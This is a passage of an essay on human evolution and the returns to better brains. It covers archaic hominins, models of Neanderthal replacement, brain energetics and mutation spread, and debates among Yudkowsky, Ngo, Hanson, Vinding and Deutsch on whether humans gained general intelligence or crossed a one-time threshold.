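Geneticists identified the Denisovans in 2010 from DNA in a finger bone found in Denisova Cave in Siberia. No one knew what their heads looked like until 2025, when Qiaomei Fu's team matched proteins and DNA from a skull at least 146,000 years old, found near Harbin in China, to the Denisovans. Another team used proteins to identify a jaw from the sea floor off Taiwan as Denisovan.

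Denisovans lived from Siberia to the subtropics, and bones from a cave high on the Tibetan Plateau show that they also lived there and butchered many kinds of animal. They mixed with modern humans, and people in New Guinea still carry a few percent of their DNA. Many Tibetans have a Denisovan gene variant that helps them live at high altitude. Archaeologists can confidently tie few tools to Denisovans, so we can infer little about their minds from their technology. They were another group with brains like ours that spread over a vast area and adapted to hard conditions, but they too disappeared.

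*Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, stood a little over a metre tall. The formula that Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues used to estimate general intelligence from brain volume gives it a score of about 1.2, slightly above the 1.0 for a chimpanzee with a brain of 390 cubic centimetres. The deposits in its cave contain stone flakes from about 190,000 to 50,000 years ago, some of them among the bones of a small extinct relative of the elephant. Archaeologists disagree about whether it hunted or scavenged these animals. Nobody has seen a wild chimpanzee make a cutting tool from stone, so a brain of roughly the same size supported a different way of life. *Homo floresiensis* may have descended from larger-brained *Homo erectus* and shrunk on its island, in which case it could have kept some of its ancestor's brain organization.

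Lee Berger's team, which found the bones of *Homo naledi* deep in the Rising Star cave system in South Africa, announced in 2023 that the species had buried its dead and engraved the cave walls. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* found the evidence inadequate. María Martinón-Torres and colleagues argued that natural processes could explain the position of the bones, and that nobody had dated the engravings or shown who made them. In 2024 Kimberly Foecke and colleagues reanalysed the soil data and found no sign that the supposed graves differed from the ground around them. Berger's team published a longer defence in 2025, but the dispute continues.

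If *Homo naledi* did bury its dead, a brain less than half the size of ours was enough for a practice that many archaeologists associate with symbolic thought. Without the burials, there is little evidence of its behaviour, because nobody has found undisputed tools with the bones. Either way, this small-brained human survived in southern Africa until long after large-brained humans had appeared, so larger-brained humans did not quickly replace all smaller-brained ones.

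### Explanations of the Neanderthals' disappearance

Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in Europe from about 45,000 to 40,000 years ago. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* suggests that some Neanderthals survived in southern Iberia until about 36,000 years ago.

Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2017), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, write that the prevailing view among archaeologists is that modern humans replaced Neanderthals because they had superior culture and technology, perhaps owing to better minds. Others think modern humans simply outnumbered them. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, a survey of 216 specialists published in 2021, found that most regard demography as the main cause but disagree about the roles of competition and climate. These explanations overlap,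 because better technology can support a larger population, which can in turn maintain more technology.

The Neanderthal population was certainly small, with estimates for the whole of Europe and western Asia running from about 5,000 to 70,000 people. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, simulated such populations without any competitors. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest. Larger ones could die out within 10,000 years when the simulations also included random variation in births and deaths and the difficulty of finding mates in a thin population. Skeletons from El Sidrón in Spain have inborn anomalies that *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* interprets as a sign of inbreeding. But small population size does not explain the timing of the extinction well, because Neanderthals had survived in small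 numbers for hundreds of thousands of years and vanished soon after modern humans arrived.

Climate change has the same weakness as an explanation. Neanderthals had recovered from earlier cold periods, and in Germany their numbers may have peaked just before modern humans arrived. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* finds that the area suited to them stayed the same or grew while their population fell. It suggests that groups had become cut off from each other. This isolation would have made them more vulnerable to any newcomer.

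Neanderthals could also have disappeared by being absorbed into modern human populations. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) treats modern humans as an unlimited supply of immigrants into small Neanderthal communities. If immigrants replace 0.5 percent of a community's genes in each generation, the Neanderthal share after n generations is 0.995^n, which falls to 2 percent after about 780 generations, or some 20,000 years. Mixing this slow would require a long overlap and would give late Neanderthals substantial modern human ancestry. But in 2018 Mateja Hajdinjak and colleagues found no sign of recent modern human ancestors in the genomes of five late Neanderthals. Absorption probably contributed to the disappearance but was not the main cause.

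### Competition between equally able species

Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, modelled how a cultural lead could have let modern humans outcompete Neanderthals. They started from the standard ecological equations for two competing species. Each population grows towards its carrying capacity, the number of individuals its territory can support, and each competitor uses up some of the other's capacity. They then assumed that a higher level of culture raises a population's carrying capacity and that a larger population produces more innovations. Under these assumptions, a small population with better technology could displace a larger one.

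Wakano and colleagues extended the model over space and replaced the level of culture with the number of skilled people. They also examined the case in which the two species are identical in learning ability, birth rate and everything else. These are the main quantities:

- The lower and higher carrying capacities, which we can set at 100 and 300 people per region.
- The number of skilled people that a region needs to reach the higher capacity, say 75.
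- The share of people who are skilled in the long run, say half. It depends on how fast people learn or invent the skill and how fast they lose it.
- The competition coefficient *b*, which gives the effect of one competitor as a fraction of the effect of one more member of one's own species. It is higher if the two live on the same food.

With these invented numbers, a population keeps its higher capacity only while it has at least 150 members. Suppose modern humans have reached that level and Neanderthals have not. If both survive, the Neanderthal population settles at (100 − 300*b*) / (1 − *b*²).

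| Competition (*b*) | Neanderthals | Modern humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71 | 293 |
| 0.2 | 42 | 292 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 297 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 300 |

In the model, Neanderthals die out once *b* passes one third, even though their brains are as good as modern humans'. If Neanderthals had reached 150 people first, modern humans would have died out instead. In the spatial version, a sparse first wave of modern humans can live beside the Neanderthals, and a denser wave with more skills can then follow and replace them.

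The model shows that a cultural head start would be enough, but not that modern humans had one or why they were ahead. It also leaves out interbreeding and the possibility that Neanderthals learned skills from modern humans.

### Replacement by chance

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, used a model that gives modern humans not even a cultural advantage. It divides Europe and the Levant into a fixed number of territories, each with one band. At each step a randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another random band takes its place. In about one step in ten, a band from Africa also tries to move in.

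In a model where neither species is better at surviving and only modern humans migrate into Europe, modern humans always replace Neanderthals eventually, because they can return after dying out there and Neanderthals cannot. With 100 territories, the descendants of a newly established modern band have only about a 1 percent chance of taking over the continent.

Kolodny and Feldman then asked whether chance could have replaced the Neanderthals fast enough, assuming that the two species coexisted for 12,000 years. For 5,000 people in bands of 50, they could reject the model only if each territory changed hands less often than about once every 500 years, or about 24 times in the whole period. If the overlap lasted just 5,000 years, the same 24 changes would require one about every 200 years, or a change in 12 percent of territories per generation. That rate is within the 2 to 30 percent that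 anthropologists have recorded in traditional societies, though those societies were mostly settled farmers.

The model also fits the failure of earlier migrations to Greece and the Levant, which did not replace the Neanderthals. Its weakness is that Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis* all seem to have disappeared in roughly the same period, over a huge area. Independent chance extinctions would not usually happen so close together. Something probably changed among modern humans, either the number of migrants or what they could do. Since people with brains of the same size had failed before, a change in numbers or culture is at least as likely as a change in the brain, although the brain was also becoming rounder then.

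### How small an advantage could have been enough

Suppose modern humans were at first a tenth as numerous as Neanderthals and had 2.5 percent more surviving children per person in each generation. They would have become ten times as numerous as Neanderthals, a hundredfold relative increase, in about 187 generations (1.025^187 ≈ 100), or less than 5,000 years. Nobody could detect an advantage this small in bones or tools, and it could have come from slightly better memory, warmer clothes, a more varied diet or friendlier relations with neighbouring bands.

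A small mental difference could therefore have decided the contest, but the result is poor evidence that one did, and even weaker evidence of steep returns to intelligence. When two species live on the same food, a slight advantage can eventually give one of them the whole territory, so we can infer little about the size of the gap in ability from how complete the victory was. Chimpanzees and humans do not compete in this way, and human power over chimpanzees comes from abilities that chimpanzees lack or have only in a weak form.

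Modern humans in Europe also gained little of that power at first from replacing the Neanderthals. They went on hunting and gathering, often in the same valleys and caves the Neanderthals had used.

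## What human evolution says about returns to better brains

A tiny advantage could have been enough for modern humans to replace the Neanderthals, so the Neanderthals' disappearance cannot show how much a better brain helps. The growth of hominin brains may be more informative, because a larger brain needs more energy in every generation. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky uses this growth, the mathematics of mutation and the lack of a rival species to argue that improvements to the brain continued to be beneficial up to the human level.

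He attributes most of the gap to better brain design rather than greater size. An organ's size can change quickly under strong selection, so he reasons that if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to make a human one, evolution would probably have done so much sooner. He also points out that the brain grew only about fourfold over the whole change, which refutes the view that each step in ability needs an exponentially larger brain.

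### Energy and the cost of thinking

An animal's brain uses energy that could otherwise go to its muscles or immune system. If a little more energy led to more surviving offspring when the immune system used it than when the brain did, animals with slightly smaller brains would leave more descendants. Brains would shrink until the extra energy led to equally many surviving offspring in either use. Yudkowsky assumes that species usually stay near this balance.

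Suppose a mutation lets the human brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. Yudkowsky compares this with more efficient lighting. People whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on electricity when bulbs become more efficient. People who have been sitting in semi-darkness may buy so much more light that their bills rise, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. If each bulb uses half the electricity, someone who buys one and a half times as much light pays less than before, and someone who buys four times as much pays double. Hominin brains grew, so Yudkowsky concludes that better design made extra brain tissue more valuable.

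We can see how much this rules out with a simple model in which the amount of thinking a brain does is its size multiplied by the efficiency of its design, its drawbacks are proportional to its size, and natural selection favours the size at which its benefits most exceed its drawbacks.

| Effect of doubling the amount of thinking | Best brain size after efficiency doubles |
|---|---|
| No further benefit, because the animal already thinks well enough | Half as large |
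| The benefit rises by a fixed amount with every doubling | Unchanged |
| The benefit rises by 19 percent | 1.26 times as large |
| The benefit rises by 41 percent | Twice as large |
| The benefit rises by 74 percent | 16 times as large |

(In the last three rows the benefit is proportional to thinking raised to the power *a*, with *a* equal to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, and the best size changes by a factor of 2^(*a*/(1 − *a*)).)

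Returns fall in every row, since doubling the thinking less than doubles the benefit. Brains can still grow as long as returns do not fall too fast. The growth of hominin brains is evidence against the top two rows but does not help us choose between the others. A brain 3.4 times as large could result from a design 39 times as efficient in the third row, 3.4 times in the fourth or 1.4 times in the last. Yudkowsky agrees that we learn "very little quantitatively" from this growth about returns to larger brains with the same design.

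Thinking may also depend on several parts of the brain that scale differently. Yudkowsky imagines meals that each need a bun and a hot dog. Every bun takes one unit of work, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on, so nine meals take 54 units. A machine that made the buns without any work would save nine units, but the tenth hot dog takes ten, so the same 54 units would still make only nine meals. A better design for one part of the brain might likewise save energy without making a larger brain worthwhile.

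### Other ways to pay for a larger brain

Brains could also have grown because energy became easier to get. In the model, making energy twice as easy to get doubles the best brain size even in the second row, with no improvement in design. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* describes the expensive brain hypothesis, which holds that a species can support a larger brain either by taking in more energy or by using less for something else. Humans do use more energy than other apes of their size, and early *Homo* ate more meat. Yudkowsky's inference requires that better design caused the growth, but a richer diet could have caused some of it.

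Energy also can't be reallocated as freely as his balance assumes. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reviews three hypotheses about how mammals meet the energy needs of large brains and finds that none holds for all groups. For large-brained apes and humans, it favours the idea that a mother's energy supply limits the early growth of her child's brain. The brain's share of energy is highest in childhood, when it takes more than 60 percent of what a resting body uses, according to *From fossils to mind*. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, notes that this delays the growth of the rest of the body, leaving children small and vulnerable for longer than young apes. If energy in these years limited brain size, better-fed mothers or more help with children would have allowed larger brains without any change in their benefit to adults.

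Yudkowsky's balance does fit the end of the growth in brain size. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives our species an average braincase volume of 1,499 millilitres in the late Old Stone Age, before the shrinkage that some anthropologists find. Yudkowsky thinks a mother's birth canal may limit the size of a baby's head, but he doubts that humans are at that limit, since some people have unusually large heads and Neanderthal brains were at least as large as ours. He concludes that there has been no strong recent selection for larger brains. If brains have shrunk, he adds, either extra thinking now leads to fewer extra offspring than it used to, or extra brain tissue now adds less thinking.

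The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian thinks it very likely that adding brain cells brings diminishing returns, partly because of the energy they use, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. But a mind that does not have to pass through a birth canal or live on foraged food would face different constraints, so the size at which human brains stopped growing does not mark a general limit on intelligence.

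### How fast a useful mutation spreads

Yudkowsky uses two standard approximations for a new mutation with a reproductive advantage *s*. The mutation has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population, and if it does, this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size.

His example is a mutation with a 3 percent advantage in a population of half a million. The natural logarithm of 500,000 is 13.12, so the mutation needs 2 × 13.12/0.03, or 875, generations to spread through the population, as he says. It has only a 6 percent chance of doing so. De Boer and colleagues' formula gives about half that chance, because it assumes that the number of offspring each individual has depends more on luck. The table repeats the calculation for smaller advantages, with generations of 25 years.

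| Advantage (*s*) | Chance of spreading | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,600 | 66,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,000 | 660,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 260,000 | 6.6 million |

A mutation with a 0.01 percent advantage would take about as long to spread as the human line has existed. Yudkowsky infers that the benefits of successive improvements to the brain cannot have shrunk very much. If each improvement had brought far fewer extra offspring than the one before, later ones would have spread extremely slowly or, more often, not at all.

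This reasoning is strongest for new mutations that change how the brain works, such as the one that activated *ARHGAP11B*, and weaker for brain size, which depends on many gene variants. Many of these variants are already common, so they are unlikely to disappear by chance, and small shifts in the frequencies of hundreds of them at once can change average brain size quickly. Animal breeders use the same process to change the size of their animals within a few dozen generations.

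By a rough calculation, the growth of hominin brains required little selection on average. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, they grew from about 450 cubic centimetres to at least 1,350 in three million years. Over 120,000 generations, that is 0.0075 cubic centimetres per generation. If half of the variation in brain size is inherited, the parents in each generation needed brains only 0.015 cubic centimetres larger than their generation's average. Selection may have been much stronger at times and reversed at others, but the average is so small that the benefits of larger brains need never have exceeded the drawbacks by much.

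The formulas also concern offspring, not ability. A better brain raises *s* only if it improves what an animal can do and the improvement leads to more surviving children. Yudkowsky mentions the mathematician John von Neumann, who had one child, although many of his colleagues considered him the cleverest person they had met. A large gain in ability can raise *s* less than a small gain that survival happens to depend on. The mutation argument therefore limits how fast the reproductive benefit of better brains could have fallen, while step 4 of the argument from chimpanzees is about ability and power.

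### Whether selection on brains became stronger

Yudkowsky notes that it took less time to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans (1.8 million years) than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* (3.2 million). If selection on brains had been equally strong throughout, the later step would have taken only 56 percent as much selection as the earlier one. But hominins who relied on intelligence to survive probably competed more through their brains than their ancestors had. If selection on brains was five times as strong in the later period, that step took 2.8 times as much selection as the earlier one (1.8 × 5/3.2). If it was twenty times as strong, the later step took 11 times as much. Brains could then have been getting harder to improve even though they were improving faster. Nobody has measured the strength of selection in either period, or how far apart the three species were in ability.

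Fossils suggest that the growth in hominin brain size sped up. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls and found that brain size, adjusted for body weight, increased over time within species. The increase was steeper in later species, with a correlation of 0.74 between a species' date and the steepness of its trend. They suggest that selection for larger brains differed in strength between species, and that the acceleration fits a feedback between brain size and something like culture, technology or language.

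Only 101 of the skulls had a matching estimate of body weight, so the researchers drew body weights for the rest at random from plausible ranges. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different draws, dates and family trees, and the result held. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* instead stresses long periods when brains barely changed, which the trend lines might average over. Even if the acceleration is real, either stronger selection or larger benefits from each improvement would produce it, and the two explanations have opposite implications for how hard it is to improve a brain.

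Yudkowsky accepts that selection may have become much stronger, but argues that it can achieve only so much in a given time because some improvements depend on others. If mutation B helps only animals that already have mutation A, selection cannot favour B until A is common. About 80 steps can follow one another in 1.8 million years if each takes 875 generations. He thinks this is why the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain and not a new organ, despite intense selection. The argument makes a large amount of new machinery unlikely, but many independent improvements could still have spread at the same time.

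### Rewards for outdoing other people

Competition within a species can make a tiny mental advantage very valuable. Suppose ten suitors compete for each mate and the cleverest always wins. A suitor who is 1 percent cleverer than the others does as well as one who is twice as clever, and ten times as well as he would by luck. Such competition could keep brains growing even if each addition helped less and less with finding food or making tools. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself, and says that to whatever extent such selection occurred, we should expect less benefit from the same improvement in a machine working on a scientific problem, where being slightly better brings no outsized reward.

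It is unclear whether rivalry drove the growth. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* reports that hominin brain size is linked with harsh and variable climates and with parasites, but much more strongly with population density, which is consistent with competition among people. Studies of living primates more often find that diet predicts brain size better than group size does, according to the review in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*. *Why big brains?* also found the strongest links with diet, but brain size was linked with two measures of social life as well. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, warn that such correlations are weak evidence of causes. Large groups may have favoured large brains, or brains may have grown for another reason and made it possible to live in large groups.

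*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) uses a mathematical model to compare explanations for the size of the human brain. In the model, females divide their energy between the brain, reproduction and the rest of the body. The brain learns skills, which bring in more energy. The females face four kinds of problem: getting food alone, getting it with a partner, competing with another individual, and competing as a pair against another pair. Human-sized brains and bodies evolved when about 60 percent of the problems involved getting food alone, 30 percent getting it with a partner, and 10 percent competing as a pair against another pair.

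In the model, rivalry between individuals started arms races, but these did not settle at a human-sized brain. *The human brain from ecology and seemingly culture* explains that beating the others came to require such an enormous brain that individuals did better by breeding early instead. Cooperation also limited brain size, because individuals could rely on their partners' brains. These results count against rivalry over food as the main cause of human brain size. The model cannot test competition for mates, because it contains only females, who reproduce without males.

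The model also bears on the energy argument, because it produces human-sized brains without steep returns. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles explain that an adult's skill in the model is proportional to her brain's mass, as long as skill levels off in adulthood. Her energy gain rises more slowly than her skill. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) approximately reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species, partly by changing how quickly the benefits of learning fall off. They fell off quickly for the smaller-brained species and slowly for modern humans, perhaps because people could keep learning from knowledge others had accumulated. In the simulated evolution of modern humans, brains grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms while skill roughly doubled.

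González-Forero also found that selection in this simulation acted only on the number of ripening egg follicles, which determines fertility, and not directly on brain size. Brains grew because the same patterns of development gave females large brains and high fertility later in life. An earlier study had concluded that selection on brain size itself must have driven the growth, but it assumed that selection on other traits did not matter. Brains were still useful in the model, because the energy that makes a female fertile depends on her skills. But his result shows that we cannot tell from brain growth alone how much natural selection rewarded thinking.

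González-Forero chose settings already known to give human-sized brains, and he says the model shows why such brains could have evolved, not why they did. With a different starting ancestor, the simulated brain can disappear under the same settings. The simulated females also matured more slowly than real ones. The model is still a useful counterexample because it reaches a human-sized brain with returns that fall throughout.

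### Why no other species caught up

Yudkowsky argues that if each improvement in intelligence were harder to evolve than the one before, the leading species would slow down and others would catch up. For example, chimpanzees should then have acquired a simple protolanguage in the time hominins took to develop theirs into a language with full grammar. He notes that millions of species are poisonous, but none has taken over the world with far better poison than its rivals. Humans, by contrast, have no close rival in intelligence, so he infers that improvements did not become much harder.

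Until recently, however, modern humans had close rivals. Neanderthals and Denisovans had brains as large as ours, and in Püschel's data brain size increased faster in Neanderthals than in any other hominin. Neanderthals were not a distant species catching up, since the common ancestor they shared with modern humans already had a fairly large brain. But several large-brained human species were alive at once 60,000 years ago, much as Yudkowsky's argument predicts for falling returns. Modern humans have no close rivals today because the other species died out.

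The argument also assumes that chimpanzees were evolving in the same direction. Natural selection favours a larger brain only where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and in a chimpanzee's forest they may not. Only elephants have a trunk like theirs, but that does not show that noses become easier to improve as they get longer. Each species also has to evolve its own improvements. Yudkowsky uses this point to explain why rich countries do not leave poor ones ever further behind, since poor countries can import knowledge but chimpanzees could not import hominin genes. It also weakens the inference from the lack of a rival species, because a species that cannot copy the leader may never catch up, whether returns are rising or falling.

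Human intelligence might also have been extraordinarily lucky. We would find ourselves on a planet where it evolved however unlikely that was, because other planets would have no one to observe them. Yudkowsky answers with an example about lockpickers. If people have five hours to open five locks, and each lock would usually take much longer than that, the few who succeed will on average have spent about as long on each lock, even if some locks are harder than others. Very unlikely steps in evolution should therefore lie hundreds of millions of years apart. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are too short for the change to have been such a step. This makes luck a less likely explanation, but evolution could have produced human intelligence reliably without steep returns to better brains.

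### Putting a number on the return

An exponent can express the return on a larger brain. It is the logarithm of the ratio between two species' outputs, divided by the logarithm of the ratio between their inputs. With an exponent of 1, doubling the input doubles the output, and with an exponent of 2, it quadruples the output. Economists call this exponent an elasticity.

The human brain is about 3.4 times as large as a chimpanzee's, and there are about 30,000 times as many people as chimpanzees. If population is treated as a power of brain size, the exponent is ln(30,000)/ln(3.4) = 10.31/1.22, or about 8.4. If that relationship held in general, a brain 10 percent larger would bring 2.2 times as large a population (1.1^8.4). That would be a very steep return, but the estimate depends heavily on which output one counts.

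| Output | Human figure divided by chimpanzee figure | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy use today | About 750,000 | 11 |
| Population today | About 30,000 | 8.4 |
| Two-year-olds' scores on social tasks, against those of ten-year-old chimpanzees | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Two-year-olds' scores on physical tasks, against those of ten-year-old chimpanzees | 1 | 0 |
| Population 100,000 years ago | About 1 (a guess) | 0 |

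The energy figure assumes that the average person uses about 25 times as much energy, including fuel and electricity, as a chimpanzee gets from food. The figures for the children use a brain ratio of 2.8 because their brains are not yet full-sized. Nobody knows how many people or chimpanzees lived 100,000 years ago. The last exponent would be 0.6 if there were twice as many people as chimpanzees, and −0.6 if there were half as many.

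The population exponent also depends on the choice of input. Humans have about 2.2 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, and using that ratio instead of brain mass raises the exponent from 8.4 to 13. African elephants have brains three times as heavy as ours and number about 400,000, so comparing them with humans gives an exponent of about −9. Brain mass is clearly the wrong input for elephants, and it may be only part of the right one for humans, since the ratio leaves out a better design and a longer childhood.

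The same calculation can't be done for people today and people 100,000 years ago. Their brains were about the same size, so the input ratio is 1 and the calculation would divide by its logarithm, which is zero. Nearly all of the 30,000-fold difference in population arose after human brains had reached their present size. The calculation that gives 8.4 therefore counts everything that has happened since then, including farming, medicine and the destruction of chimpanzee forests, as an effect of larger brains.

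A zero for early humans could be just as misleading in the other direction. They may already have been able to accumulate knowledge in a way that chimpanzees could not, but had not been doing so for long. In that case, the growth rate of their knowledge or population would be a better measure of what their brains brought them. If the early human population doubled about every 14,000 years while the chimpanzee population stayed level, the ratio of the two growth rates would be infinite, and no exponent could describe it.

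## Whether humans crossed a one-time threshold or gained a general core

If human knowledge was already growing 100,000 years ago while chimpanzee knowledge stood still, the important difference between the species was a process that only humans had. Humans may have gained a core of general intelligence, which a better mind than ours might have more of. Or they may have crossed a threshold, such as language or cumulative culture, that a species crosses only once. Most writers on the subject think both explanations are partly right, but disagree about how much of the gap was a one-time gain.

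### Skills that no ancestor needed

The case for a general core is that abilities selected for finding food and dealing with other people also let humans do algebra and build rockets, neither of which helped our ancestors have more children. Yudkowsky finds it extraordinary that people play chess with a visual system that evolved to spot tigers, and program computers with brains that evolved to make bows and arrows.

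In a 2021 exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky points out that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", so people must design cars with abilities that evolved for something else. He thinks hard problems break down into many smaller ones, which a few patterns of thought can solve in almost any field. Someone shaping a hand axe has to imagine the finished tool, work out which blows would produce it, and change the plan when a flake breaks off badly. A mathematician also works towards a theorem through intermediate results, and tries another route when one fails.

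Most animals survive without a general core of intelligence. In a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky imagines creatures that evolve arithmetic one case at a time. First they can add five to a number, and later they can add six to odd numbers. Eventually these special cases cover nearly every sum the creatures meet, so a general ability to add would bring them no extra offspring. It would help only creatures that kept meeting unfamiliar sums.

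Ngo offers another reason for human generality. Genes can carry very little of what parents know, so children have to learn about the world for themselves. He thinks people would be much worse at unfamiliar tasks if genes could carry more, and Yudkowsky agrees. But chimpanzees' genes can carry no more than ours, so this limit alone cannot explain the difference between the species.

Yudkowsky says that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, a phrase he prefers to "general intelligence". He does not claim that humans can think about everything equally well, and his wording leaves room for some general ability in other primates, which the general factor across species also hints at. His example of a concept that chimpanzees cannot grasp at all is the number thirty-seven.

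Ngo and Yudkowsky, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), disagree about how much the brain must have changed. Ngo doubts that its basic workings went through a major transition, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and had so little time to diverge. He suggests that chimpanzees have a good deal of general intelligence but lack various small adaptations that would direct it towards technology. Their ancestors had no accumulated culture to learn from, so there was little selection for those adaptations. Yudkowsky replies that he has a more detailed picture of what changed but will not publish it, because he thinks a correct account would help people build dangerous AI.

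Similar anatomy is weak evidence for similar thinking, since a few changes in wiring or timing can have large effects. Apes raised by people from infancy grew up around human culture, but their abilities still levelled off early. Ngo's explanation therefore depends heavily on the small adaptations, and if these let a child learn almost anything from other people, they begin to look like a general core.

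A different objection is that people have also shaped algebra to suit their brains. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene found that learning to read takes over a patch of visual cortex that otherwise recognizes objects and faces, and that this patch is in much the same place whatever the script. Teachers keep the notations that pupils can learn and drop the others, so the ease with which people learn mathematics makes their minds seem more general than they are. The objection is weaker for rocketry, because whether a rocket flies doesn't depend on whether its theory suits a human brain.

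Yudkowsky's 2008 account of human origins also had no single decisive change. He guessed that modelling other minds improved the modelling of one's own. On this account, self-modelling made recursion possible, recursion led to language, and language led to politics, which strengthened selection for outwitting rivals. He thought each step made the next more likely, and that the series never began in chimpanzees. He summarized the process as "we fell up the stairs", but admitted that the fossil record cannot confirm the order.

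### Gains that come only once

Vinding thinks humans have already taken the largest steps in science and technology. He argues that physicists already predict the movements of the planets so accurately that a cleverer species could improve the predictions only slightly, and that biologists could discover evolution by natural selection only once. People went from using only the energy in their food to harvesting hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, and he regards any further increase as a difference of quantity.

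He also thinks most of the gap opened late, between early humans and living ones, with little change in the brain. Early humans could presumably have learned modern physics, but they had nobody to teach them. If he is right, comparing chimpanzee and human brains would leave most of the gap unexplained.

Vinding's date for the leap fits the archaeological evidence well, but it weakens his claim that the leap cannot happen again. The process he describes unfolded gradually and sped up in recent centuries, so it is hard to picture as a single step from zero to one. Planetary motion is also an example that favours his claim. Isaac Newton could explain the orbits of the planets in 1687, when nobody could prevent smallpox with a vaccine or send a message by wire. People in 1800 already had language, writing, Newton's physics and thousands of years of accumulated technology, and the population has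 since grown eightfold. Later gains in power may still be very large even if later gains in understanding are smaller than the first.

Chess is Vinding's evidence that humans may be close to the ceiling in some skills. On the usual rating scale, a young beginner scores about 300, and Magnus Carlsen, the best human player ever, reached 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would score about 3,600, so the best human is much nearer to perfection than to a beginner. But a careful player can often force a draw, which limits how far ahead even a perfect opponent can get, and few activities outside games have such a limit.

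Hanson emphasizes that useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so the changes in human brains could spread only as humans did. Among people, an innovation also spreads by imitation and conversation, which reduces the lead of whoever had it first. Similarly, in another of his 2021 conversations with Yudkowsky, Ngo says he thinks culture was a sharp threshold for humans because there was no other intelligent species to learn it from. If there had been, he says, humans would have developed more gradually.

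If Hanson and Ngo are right, the size of the gap between humans and chimpanzees depends partly on isolation and overstates what the change in the brain achieved. But chimpanzees could watch people use fire and spears for hundreds of thousands of years and adopted neither. They were cut off from human genes, and their limited ability to learn also cut them off from human ideas.

### Whether people can understand anything

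The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people can understand anything that any being could understand. He draws an analogy to computers, which past a low level of complexity can all run the same programs, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations becomes universal in a similar jump, and that humans have made it. Another mind might think faster or remember more, but people can get extra speed and memory from machines. If he is right, no being could surpass humans in understanding the way humans surpass chimpanzees.

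Hanson reaches a similar conclusion in a passage that Vinding quotes. He writes that goldfish cannot understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, whereas people can already reason about many kinds of mind, including minds more capable than their own.

Yudkowsky disputes the version of this idea in Greg Egan's 2002 novel *Schild's Ladder*, in which, by a "General Intelligence Theorem", human-level minds can think about anything thinkable. He replies that many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, and that some probably never could. If such a person were immortal and never got bored, they could simulate John von Neumann's brain by following simple written rules on an endless paper tape. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person still would not. Yudkowsky adds that an immortal mouse could also carry out such a simulation,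 so being able to do it is little evidence of what a mind can do.

A defender of Deutsch can answer that people who fail at linear algebra lacked interest or good teaching. Nobody can test that properly, because the claim allows learners unlimited time. If one mind needs a century to learn what another learns in an afternoon, both may be able to understand the same things in principle, but the faster one will have far more power. So even if Deutsch is right about what humans can understand, minds far more powerful than ours would still be possible.

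Yudkowsky thinks universality would matter most if human-level abstraction were enough to grasp every useful technology. The future technologies that people can now imagine all seem graspable, but that would be true even if others were beyond human understanding, because people cannot list technologies they are unable to conceive of.

### The chain of replies

Yudkowsky's 2013 report presents the argument about one-time gains as a series of replies, starting with how to divide the credit for human achievements. Humans have nuclear weapons and chimpanzees do not, but the more of this difference we attribute to population size and writing, the less we can attribute to human brains.

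The first reply is that communication and individual ability depend on each other. Yudkowsky imagines chimpanzees that could pass skills directly from brain to brain, and thinks they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. If a species' achievements equal its individual ability multiplied by how well it shares knowledge, and both start at 1, then raising ability to 10 adds 9 units and raising sharing to 100 adds 99. Raising both adds 999. Of those units, 891 require both changes, and there is no correct way to divide them between ability and sharing.

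A sceptic can accept this and still say that sharing knowledge is a threshold humans have already crossed. Yudkowsky answers that we may be only 1 percent of the way across, because we cannot copy a complete skill from one person to another. Thousands of telepathic Einsteins, he argues, would share thoughts far better than we do.

The sceptic next replies that the first 1 percent may matter most. Suppose a society's abilities depend on how many people's worth of thinking its members can combine.

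| Population | No sharing | 1% sharing | Perfect sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
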